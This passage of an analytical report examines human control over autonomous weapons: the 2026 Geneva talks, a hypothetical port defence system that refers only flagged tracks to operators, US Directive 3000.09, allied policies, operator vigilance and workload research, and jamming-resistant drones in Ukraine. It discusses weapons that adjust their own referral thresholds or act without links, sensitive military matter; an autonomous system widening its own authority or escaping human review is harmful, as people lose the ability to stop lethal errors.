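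A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how it was then weakened. By Thursday evening, all of its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it was reduced to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained an offer to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

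The conference accepted this version just before five on Saturday morning, according to the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The experts now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. They will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

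Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, since either can veto any move towards binding rules, and that states serious about the subject will have to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way. Such a treaty could be much stricter about human control than the September report, but the states that build the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join it.

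### The port system under the adopted text

The port's system is an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, even though it refers some decisions to the operator. Most of the 10,000 daily tracks never reach the operator, and the system can identify, select and engage those objects by itself. The commander's target profile does not change this, because it only describes a category and the system still finds the members. Most targets are uncrewed drones, but the system still qualifies because it can also sink a crewed boat. If the commander set the software to require approval before every shot, the system might still count as an autonomous weapon, as long as someone could switch that setting off. If the system takes data from the harbour's civilian radar, Sari's worry applies, and the radar may be part of the weapon too.

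It is harder to say who makes the legal assessment, and when. The operator can make one for each referred track. For the rest, only the commander can make it, and must do so when switching the system on. The flag cannot replace that assessment, because the law places its duties on people. If control may be indirect, the commander's choices of zone, hours and target profile are part of the assessment, and so are the system's penalties for hitting a civilian and for missing a drone. If the commander has never seen those penalties, part of the assessment has been left to an engineer.

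The commander must also have some idea of what the weapon will do. In the case of the families fleeing by night in fast boats, whom the system mistakes for attackers, a critic could have argued under the December and July drafts that using the system was prohibited because the commander was unable to anticipate and limit its effects. The adopted report requires that people *can* understand the weapon's use and expected effects. The Chair had changed a similar clause on 3 September, because a state can hardly guarantee that anyone does understand. A thorough manual that nobody has read might satisfy the new wording, so the omission that Minor and Moyes found in the 2024 draft remains in a milder form.

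The commander does set the port system's zone, hours and kinds of target, and limits of this type are not on 한겨레21's list of dropped safeguards. The limit on the number of engagements is. Suppose the system mistakes one local type of fishing boat for an attacker, and twelve such boats come home at dusk. With a limit of three engagements, the system would have to stop after the third and wait for a person to check. Without a limit, it could fire on all twelve without referring any to a person, because its confidence would be high each time. A cap is crude, but unlike the flag, it does not depend on the system detecting its own mistake. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt all asked for the limit to be restored.

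Whether the system may adjust its own referral threshold depends on the clause that seems to have been dropped. During a raid, as the queue grows and waiting becomes more dangerous, a formula that people approved could make the system refer a narrower range of tracks than on a quiet day, without anyone touching a control. Under Turkey's reading of the old clause, that would be an autonomous function within authorized limits. A system that learned to refer fewer tracks because operators had approved most of its recent referrals would be changing the formula itself. The December draft mentioned changes through real-time machine learning, so it would arguably have required a person to intervene first.

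Even then, a government could have argued that a referral threshold is not a mission parameter, since it changes neither the targets nor the zone. That would have been a poor argument, because the threshold determines which boats the system may fire on without asking a person. With the clause gone, the government would not need it. The general requirement of control and human judgment would still apply, and a critic could say that a weapon which decides for itself how often to consult people is not under their control, but the adopted text would no longer settle the matter.

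The last test is whether people can stop the system. The December draft accepted either timely deactivation or a mechanism for the weapon to disable itself, and Human Rights Watch found the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon in the July draft. 한겨레21 does not list this ability among the dropped safeguards, so it probably survived. The port's commander has a switch and would pass. However, the switch turns off the whole defence, which nobody will want to do during a raid. Someone also has to see a reason to use it, and in the case of the twelve fishing boats, the screen would show twelve hostile tracks and a system working normally.

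## Human judgment in national directives

Soldiers and weapon designers work under their own governments' directives, whatever diplomats agree in Geneva. One of the most detailed is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public version dates from 2023.

### Which version is in force

The department issued the directive in November 2012, made administrative changes in 2017 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is probably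 still in force.

The memorandum directs the department to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so it neither protects the current standard nor orders its removal. This worried Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who wrote to the Secretary of Defense a week later. He asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

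Congress could make the standard harder to remove. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put it into a draft of the 2027 defence bill in June. The draft would also require records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Both would help investigators find missed flags. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

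### What "appropriate levels" requires

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or specify when people must exercise this judgment.

The same document explains how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so the requirement for human judgment can't mean that a person must approve each engagement. Before development starts, senior officials check that the design allows for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" envisioned for the weapon. Judgment during planning therefore counts, and at the port much of it could take the form of prior control.

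Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this. *Providence* had objected to the same claim two years earlier.

The directive is more demanding about what people must know. The screen must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform itself. The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. A commander at the port who did not know what the flag tends to miss would not meet this requirement. The American rule is stricter on this point than the report adopted in Geneva,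 which requires only that people be able to understand the weapon.

The directive is vaguer about how often the weapon may go wrong. Its goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which, according to its glossary, does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fired would be useless. Officials must set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures, so someone would still have to decide whether one missed flag a day at the port is acceptable.

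### Three classes of weapon

The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target.
- An **autonomous** weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.
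- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

A "specific target group" is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of tank is not specific enough, so choosing a target profile does not count as selecting the targets. The Chair in Geneva made much the same distinction.

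The port's system works like a semi-autonomous weapon when it refers a track to the operator, because the operator then selects the target. It handles all other tracks autonomously. The directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous, so adding a referral function to an autonomous weapon does not move it into the less regulated semi-autonomous class, however often it refers tracks.

The directive does not apply to mines, so it does not address the long-lived naval mine, one of the clearest failures of meaningful human control. Its treatment of software is less clear. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still read the definition as covering drones and missiles, although the software that commands them may soon select the targets. It recommends that the update explicitly cover that software. This would be useful for selective deferral, because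 one program might contain the flag for hundreds of drones.

### Senior review and its exceptions

An autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. A second review takes place before troops receive the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

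The first review checks, among other things, whether the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" and the plans for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In a weapon that defers selectively, this logic includes the flag. The reviewers therefore have good reason to ask how the port's designers chose their penalties, although the directive does not require them to examine such numbers.

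Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and select only materiel (equipment) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only materiel
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack

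The port's system would probably qualify for the second exception if it engaged only drones. It would need an operator who could stop an engagement, but the definition concerns whether the design allows this. The system could therefore meet the definition even if its operator was busy with referrals and not watching the other tracks.

The exception is harder to apply to boats, which are equipment but may have crews, and a slow boat may not be part of a "time-critical or saturation" attack. The 2012 version of the exception expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version uses only the word "materiel", so whether it covers crewed vehicles is more open to dispute. If the exception covered drones alone, the commander would need senior approval to add boats to the target profile later.

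The exception for defence covers the weapons that leave an operator the least time to think. There is a practical case for this when the targets are missiles, but it means the most senior officials may never examine the systems in which the human role is weakest.

In cases of urgent military need, one of the reviewing officials may also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but it still requires legal reviews in a separate paragraph that the waiver clause does not mention, so a waiver seems to leave that requirement in place. A provision drafted for the US Code, reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to notify Congress of any waiver and explain it.

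Outsiders know little about how the reviewers interpret "appropriate". *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon when DefenseScoop asked about the review process.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets become substantially different from those the reviewers approved. Smaller changes also require testing, to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. If engineers retrained the port's flag on last month's traffic, they would have to test it again. These rules give the United States a domestic safeguard close to the one that the Geneva talks seem to have dropped. However, they concern changes to the weapon's design and may not apply to a referral threshold that moves by an approved formula.

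### A rule for when the weapon must ask

One clause of the directive works much like a referral rule. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

Suppose the port's commander allows engagements within five kilometres of the harbour mouth. The system starts to engage a drone at four kilometres, but the drone turns and passes the five-kilometre limit before the gun can fire. The system must then drop the engagement or get an answer from the operator before continuing.

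The clause changed between versions:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that trigger it | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What the weapon must do to continue | "Seek" operator input | "Obtain" operator input |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" may have been only editorial, but it affects what a weapon may do when nobody answers its request for human input. Under the old wording, a designer could have argued that a weapon complied if it asked, waited ten seconds and then fired. The new wording does not allow the weapon to continue without an answer. On the other hand, "sufficient confidence" is a weaker promise than "ensure", though probably a more realistic one, because it takes many tests to show that a flag rarely fails.

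A firm ban on continuing alone also makes the system more likely to consult a person. For the track rated 97% likely to be hostile, with a default of holding fire, a referral on a quiet day was worthwhile only if the operator answered at least 63% of the time. Otherwise, the system did better to shoot by itself. Outside its limits, the system can only drop the target, with an expected loss of 48.5, or ask. Asking adds a loss of 10 for the wait and saves about 45.5 whenever the operator answers, so it is worthwhile if the operator answers at least 22% of the time.

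The clause's main weakness as a way to flag decisions for human review is that only limits people set in advance trigger it. It does not require the system to refer a decision to a human when the system's assessment is uncertain, the stakes are high or the law calls for judgment. A soldier surrendering inside the zone during the permitted hours would not trigger it, nor would the missile launcher beside the hidden shelter.

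A commander could strengthen the clause by writing better limits. "Other relevant constraints" could arguably include a ban on the system engaging without human approval when the chance that a track is civilian is above 1%. The directive would then forbid shots that the system's own trade-off calculation would allow. But the directive does not require the commander to set such a limit.

### When the link is lost

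A system can refer a decision to an operator only if it can reach one. The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones, to plan for failed or poor communications. In those conditions, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected.

The 2023 version omits this clause, so it is no longer in force as a separate rule. At the time, a U.S. Department of Defense official called the reissue "a clarification, not a major change".

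The practical difference may be small in this case. A weapon that failed the old clause could not skip senior review, but senior officials could still approve it. The same is true now, for a different reason. A drone designed to pick new targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode, so it no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous and needs the review unless another exception applies.

The 2023 text no longer contains a plain instruction that engineers could test by cutting the communications link and observing what the weapon did. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and calls for designers to minimize the consequences, but does not specify how.

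Armies most want autonomy in this situation. CSIS notes that most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator and become useless when an enemy cuts it. A military could let drones choose their own targets whenever they are jammed. Under selective deferral, the machine would then decide every case it had flagged for a human, and the enemy would choose when this happened. The old clause would have made holding fire the default for targets the operator had not yet selected.

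### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. By early April, one federal court had issued a preliminary injunction in the dispute and another had refused an emergency request by Anthropic, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website.

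The dispute bears on the standard of human judgment because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review, so a promise to allow any lawful use could include them. The directive is also a policy that the department can waive or rewrite, so a company that relied on it as a limit would have less protection than one with its own clause in the contract. The government argues that elected leaders and military commanders, rather than suppliers, should decide how the armed forces fight.

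The June memorandum sided with the government in that argument. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy.

Suppose a company had supplied the port's flag and then discovered that it missed people who were surrendering. Under the memorandum, the company could warn the government and offer a correction, but could not switch the system off. The memorandum does require AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, but those people would be government personnel.

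### Britain, NATO and Australia

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A few months later, a parliamentarian asked how the ministry would turn this requirement into guidance officers could use to decide which weapons and practices are acceptable.

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook for military AI is now Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The Cove gives the JSP 936 standard as "appropriate human oversight", and says the 2022 policy treats human involvement as the way to achieve meaningful human control. Oversight suggests someone who watches the weapon, whereas involvement could include its designers. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British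 government defence scientists Boardman and McNeish look for human involvement throughout a system's life.

At the port, the context might justify letting the system handle fast drones by itself, but perhaps not slow boats.

NATO adopted its principles of responsible use in 2021 and revised them in 2024. As quoted in The Cove, they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The American directive includes almost the same words in a list of ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The words apply to all military AI, including software that schedules repairs. They concern how people behave rather than what a weapon must let them do. A port commander who carefully chose the zone, hours and target profile, and accepted responsibility for the results, could probably satisfy them without looking at any individual track.

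The Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in March 2026. The policy requires uses of AI to be lawful, follow a set of values and have controls in proportion to the risk. In its summary, *Artificial intelligence*, the department adds that individuals will remain accountable for decisions that AI supports. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires Australia to review the legality of every new weapon. The Cove objects that none of this gives a commander a standard to apply when a machine recommends a strike.

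| Rule | Who must judge | What they judge | When | Would a weapon that asks only in flagged cases pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | The use of force | Planning or operation | Yes, with senior approval or under an exception |
| British policy and JSP 936 | People whose role depends on the context | How a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets | Depends on the context | Probably, for some targets |
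| NATO's principles | People responsible for military AI | Any use of AI | No fixed moment | Probably |
| Australia's policy | Accountable individuals, and legal reviewers for new weapons | Lawfulness, values and risk | Legal review before use, with no published standard for the moment of attack | Unclear, but the published principles do not rule it out |

None of these rules, as published, requires a person to consider every target. They also don't specify which situations a weapon must refer to a person, apart from the American clause on engagements that exceed their limits. A government that wanted dependable referrals would have to require them in the weapon's specifications or the commander's orders.

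The Cove suggests procedures that military units could adopt in the meantime, including a "second pair of eyes" rule. A second person would have to approve a strike recommended by AI if the expected harm to civilians exceeded a set threshold, or if the recommendation came from an ally's system. This is selective deferral from one person to another. Unlike the port's formula, the rule has a trigger that does not depend on the machine's estimates, because whether the system came from an ally is already known.

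That trigger addresses a problem for allies. According to The Cove, Australian commanders who deploy with partners work to whatever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool. In its example, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to decide on a strike that a partner's AI model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The officer spends some of that time asking a legal adviser whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's.

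## Whether a person can answer in time

The Australian officer with 90 seconds to decide was at least already looking at the screen. An operator who answers referrals may have had nothing to do for 15 minutes, or may have three other tracks waiting. The operator has to notice the referral, understand the situation and decide before the target arrives or disappears.

### Staying alert

Radar operators in the Second World War missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and found a clear decline in detection after the first half hour, as Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Urging people to concentrate had no effect, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. On some demanding tasks the decline starts within five minutes, according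 to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

Selective deferral avoids part of this problem, because an alarm can sound at each referral. The operator has to stay vigilant only to catch what the system fails to flag, but is a poor safeguard against those misses because they are rare. With the better of the port's two workable settings, the operator would have to spot 5 critical tracks a day among more than 9,400 that the system handles by itself. Some of the classic experiments had about 30 targets an hour, and in one from the 1960s, people caught a smaller share of the targets when targets were rarer.

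The port could give operators breaks if it hired more staff. Feedback is harder to provide, because if a boat turns away, nobody may ever find out what it was. The right remedy also depends on the cause, which is disputed. If tired operators become reluctant to report doubtful cases, a commander can tell them to report more. That won't help if they have stopped attending to the screen altogether, which Klein and Feltmate think is possible.

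### Rebuilding the picture

Most of the research on sudden handovers concerns cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then prompt the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one large set of studies it cites, drivers took over in 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically need far longer than the mean. Claims Journal (2017) reports that drivers in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent.

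Under Liang and colleagues' definition, timing stops when the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or brake. A driver can brake without knowing what is ahead, so these figures are closer to the time needed to press a button than to the time needed to understand the situation.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested understanding more directly. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and say which were faster or slower than their own. Counts of the cars improved little after about 7 seconds of viewing, and placements improved little after about 12. Judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. People who felt they had too little time did not reliably do worse, so an operator's sense of having seen enough may be unreliable.

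Lu and colleagues describe other driving experiments with similar results. Few drivers got past a hazard safely with two seconds' warning, but many more did with five or eight seconds. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

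The exact times don't apply to a weapon. The port's operator does not have to steer, may already be watching the area, and can get a summary from the software. But the operator may see only a symbol on a screen instead of a real road, and has to decide whether to kill someone. Lu and colleagues' participants made no decisions. Weapon operators, like drivers, can probably respond long before they understand the situation, and some probably need much longer than the average. The slow judgment of speed is also worrying for the port, where it matters whether a boat is closing in or drifting past.

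Asking earlier gives a person more time to answer, but Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. An operator might do the same with a referral about a boat that is still ten kilometres away and behaving normally.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Operators therefore get the hardest cases but lose the skill to handle them, because the machine does the everyday work.

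Selective deferral deliberately keeps routine cases away from the operator. If the port's system refers one track in a hundred, the operator sees only doubtful tracks and gradually becomes less familiar with how an ordinary fishing boat moves at dusk. The system may not account for this when it calculates the value of referral. If testers measured the operator's error rates on ordinary traffic, the operator will do worse than that on the referred tracks, and the system will overestimate how much referral helps.

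The port could send the operator some routine tracks for practice, or run regular exercises. Either would take up some of the attention that selective deferral was supposed to save.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Engineers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a formula called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives it as

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*,

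where *NT*, the neglect time, is how long a robot can manage alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *IT*, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If an interceptor drone at the port can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise ten. If it can work alone for only one minute during a raid, the same operator can supervise two. A staffing ratio that works on a quiet day can therefore be five times too high when it matters.

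Earlier experiments found that one person could supervise at most around 8 to 12 robots. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit for simulated drones inspecting buildings. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average, which gives an estimated limit, or fan-out, of 10.6 drones per person. Six experienced pilots then supervised fleets of three sizes.

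| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status and safety (1 is perfect) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Pilots got the most done with 15 drones, but they knew much less about what the drones were doing than they had with five. A commander who looked only at output would choose 15 and miss this loss of awareness. With larger fleets, pilots also tended to stop directing the drones and deal only with problems, which is something like selective deferral, although no one had designed it. Six pilots are too few to give precise numbers, but the pattern is plausible.

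In a US military field exercise in November 2021, one commander at a time directed a swarm of ground robots and drones through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. The commander's estimated workload reached overload in only 3.2% of 12,181 readings. Commanders gave group-level orders, such as "survey this building", and the software chose which robots would carry them out. In an Oregon State University account of the tests, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback picking a play.

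The exercise provides little evidence about referrals, because the robots rarely needed a person to identify something for them. Machine-readable tags stood in for enemies, bystanders and bombs, and a robot that read a tag could look up what it represented. Adams and colleagues also measured the commanders' workload, not how well they judged targets. One person can probably send a hundred robots around a town, but the exercise does not show whether that person could also decide a hundred doubtful cases.

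Operators also have trouble when a swarm suddenly grows. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to watch simulated swarms and say which colour of drone had disappeared. Changing the swarm by two or four drones made little consistent difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more at once, the kind of jump an air raid produces.

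### Sixty referrals in ten minutes

If a raid on the port produces 60 referrals in ten minutes and the operator needs a minute for each, the operator can answer only 10, and the other 50 go unanswered.

Even those 10 answers may come too late. Suppose an answer is useless two minutes after the referral. An operator who takes the referrals in order answers the first 60 seconds after it arrives, the second after 110 seconds and the third after 160, and the delay keeps growing. Only two of the 60 referrals get an answer in time. If the software drops expired referrals, the operator can give 10 useful answers in the same ten minutes, so the order of the queue matters more here than the operator's speed.

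Six operators could keep up if the referrals came at perfectly regular intervals. If all 60 came at once, the port would need 30 operators, and most would have nothing to do on other days. The system could also refer fewer tracks, as it does when waiting becomes more harmful, but then it would decide more of the doubtful tracks by itself.

### What happens to the other fifty

A self-driving car that gets no answer from a person can slow down, and the drones in Xu and colleagues' simulator can hover or fly home. These defaults are fairly safe because the task can wait. The port has no equivalent default, because the raid continues whatever the port's weapons do.

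Suppose 40 of the 50 unanswered tracks are hostile drones and 10 are civilian boats or aircraft. The table uses the same penalties as before, 50 for each drone let through and 1,000 for each civilian track hit.

| Default action | Drones let through | Civilian tracks hit | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 40 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Fire | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Return to base (interceptor drones) | 40 | 0 | 2,000, plus the loss of the interceptors for the rest of the raid |
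| Let the system decide, if it is right 90% of the time | 4 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Let the system decide, if it is right 70% of the time | 12 | 3 | 3,600 |

Firing on everything is by far the worst choice. Holding fire protects the people on the boats, but some of the 40 drones may then hit dockworkers or homes.

With these numbers, widening the machine's authority beats holding fire only if the system is right on more than about 83% of the unanswered tracks. Its accuracy on these tracks is probably well below its average, because it flagged them, often when it was unsure. A commander who wants this default should first see test results for flagged tracks alone.

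The default can vary by target. The port could hold fire on anything that might carry a crew, and let the system decide whether to shoot at small, fast objects that could not carry one. That would prevent more drone damage than a general order to hold fire, and put people at less risk than a general permission to shoot.

Operators also need to know what the system does by default. ARI, a US policy group, describes an accident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The change automatically triggered an engagement that destroyed another friendly aircraft. The director either didn't know this would happen or had forgotten under pressure.

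### Drones that go on without their pilots

In Ukraine, jamming regularly cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides have responded by letting drones do more by themselves.

The best-documented version is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last part of its flight. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said of a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes intercepted video of a drone that locked onto a target and continued after losing its signal. According to Trench Art, short-range drones got this guidance on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026.

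If a pilot chose the target before the link failed, the drone resembles a missile that has locked on, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre, long enough for a civilian car to pull up or a soldier to surrender.

Letting the drone choose the target after the link has gone would be a larger step, one that the Pentagon's old lost-link clause ruled out for semi-autonomous weapons. There is less public evidence of this. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that onboard AI analyses live video to identify military equipment in the final phase, but that could mean confirming a target that someone has already picked. The Hornet, a US-made drone that Ukraine uses against Russian convoys, can reportedly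 identify targets automatically. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that it is very difficult to establish what part the AI plays in the decision to strike. The manufacturer would not discuss it, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

One version of Russia's Molniya attack drone works without the usual radio link to an operator. Ukraine announced its first confirmed interception of one in July 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026).

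The most extreme case is a still unconfirmed report, discussed in Small Wars Journal (2026), that in about mid-2024 ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and struck with no human input into the final decision. If the report is true, the drones acted without operators because someone had planned the attack that way, not because jamming had cut the link.

The record supports only the claim that both sides use drones that can finish an attack without a link to an operator, and that outsiders usually can't tell how much the software decides. Even this is a problem for selective deferral, because if a drone continues by default when no answer comes, jamming gives it more authority when its sensors may also be under attack.

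### Would five seconds be enough?

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress set a minimum human decision window of five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive it when a mission required, but would have to notify Congress. Defences that cannot wait would be exempt, such as systems that protect vehicles from rockets and guns that shoot down mortar rounds. The rule would mainly cover attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles and ships, and the armed forces could require longer windows.

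ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the choice of a five-second delay. It argues that people can't build even minimal awareness in under three seconds, and that they gain most of the awareness they will get by about seven. Research on identifying friendly and enemy forces found that ten-second delays in position updates made identification significantly worse. Five seconds falls between the three-second minimum and the ten-second delay. A longer delay might also put American forces at a disadvantage against an enemy with no delay.

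The evidence for the lower limit is reasonable, and five seconds is clearly better than two. But in the driving study by Lu and colleagues that the proposal relies on, people kept improving at placing cars until about 12 seconds and at judging speeds until at least 20. The evidence for the upper limit is weaker. Old position data can mislead an operator, but that doesn't show that an operator with live data does worse by thinking for ten seconds.

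ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum and accepts that it would not have fixed the Patriot's problem, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had a little under ten seconds. It also acknowledges that operators need training and a screen that shows the reasons for a recommendation. Both would help reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

At the port, the exemption for incoming weapons would probably cover attack drones but not boats. The operator usually has minutes to decide about a boat anyway. The rule would still be useful because it would stop a designer from building a system that fired on boats as soon as it classified them.

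A five-second delay on each shot would do less for an overloaded operator. At five seconds each, the raid's 60 referrals would take five minutes, so one person could in theory look at all of them in half the raid's duration. Five seconds is enough time to notice that a "drone" is following an airliner's route, but not to call a boat by radio or ask whether anyone is sheltering in a warehouse. The delay also doesn't guarantee that the operator is looking at the right track during those five seconds. ARI intends a person's approval to be the normal requirement, but a law that specified only the delay would let a weapon wait five seconds and fire without that approval.

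A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 17 July 2026 focuses more on who is responsible. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), it would have the Pentagon identify the people who authorize, supervise and can stop each use of force, and ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" when the use is intentionally lethal. But identifying these people does not give them time to answer, and oversight alone could mean one operator with 60 referrals.

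Liang and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach for cars, in which the system predicts how long the driver will need and adds a margin. A weapon's designers could similarly base the response window on the check the operator has to make. For a boat, the window would have to cover a radio call and a reasonable wait for the reply.

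## Whether the person judges or only approves

An operator who has time to call a boat by radio may still skip the call and accept the system's label, because the label is usually right, other tracks are waiting, and disagreeing takes effort. Automation bias can then lead the operator to approve a referred case without judging it.

One test of whether a person is judging or only approving is whether their answer would have changed if the machine had been wrong. Suppose the port's system suggests a label, "hostile" or "civilian", for each of 100 referred tracks, and gets 10 wrong.

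| Operator | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 10) | Right suggestions rejected (of 90) | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 1 | 9 | 18 |
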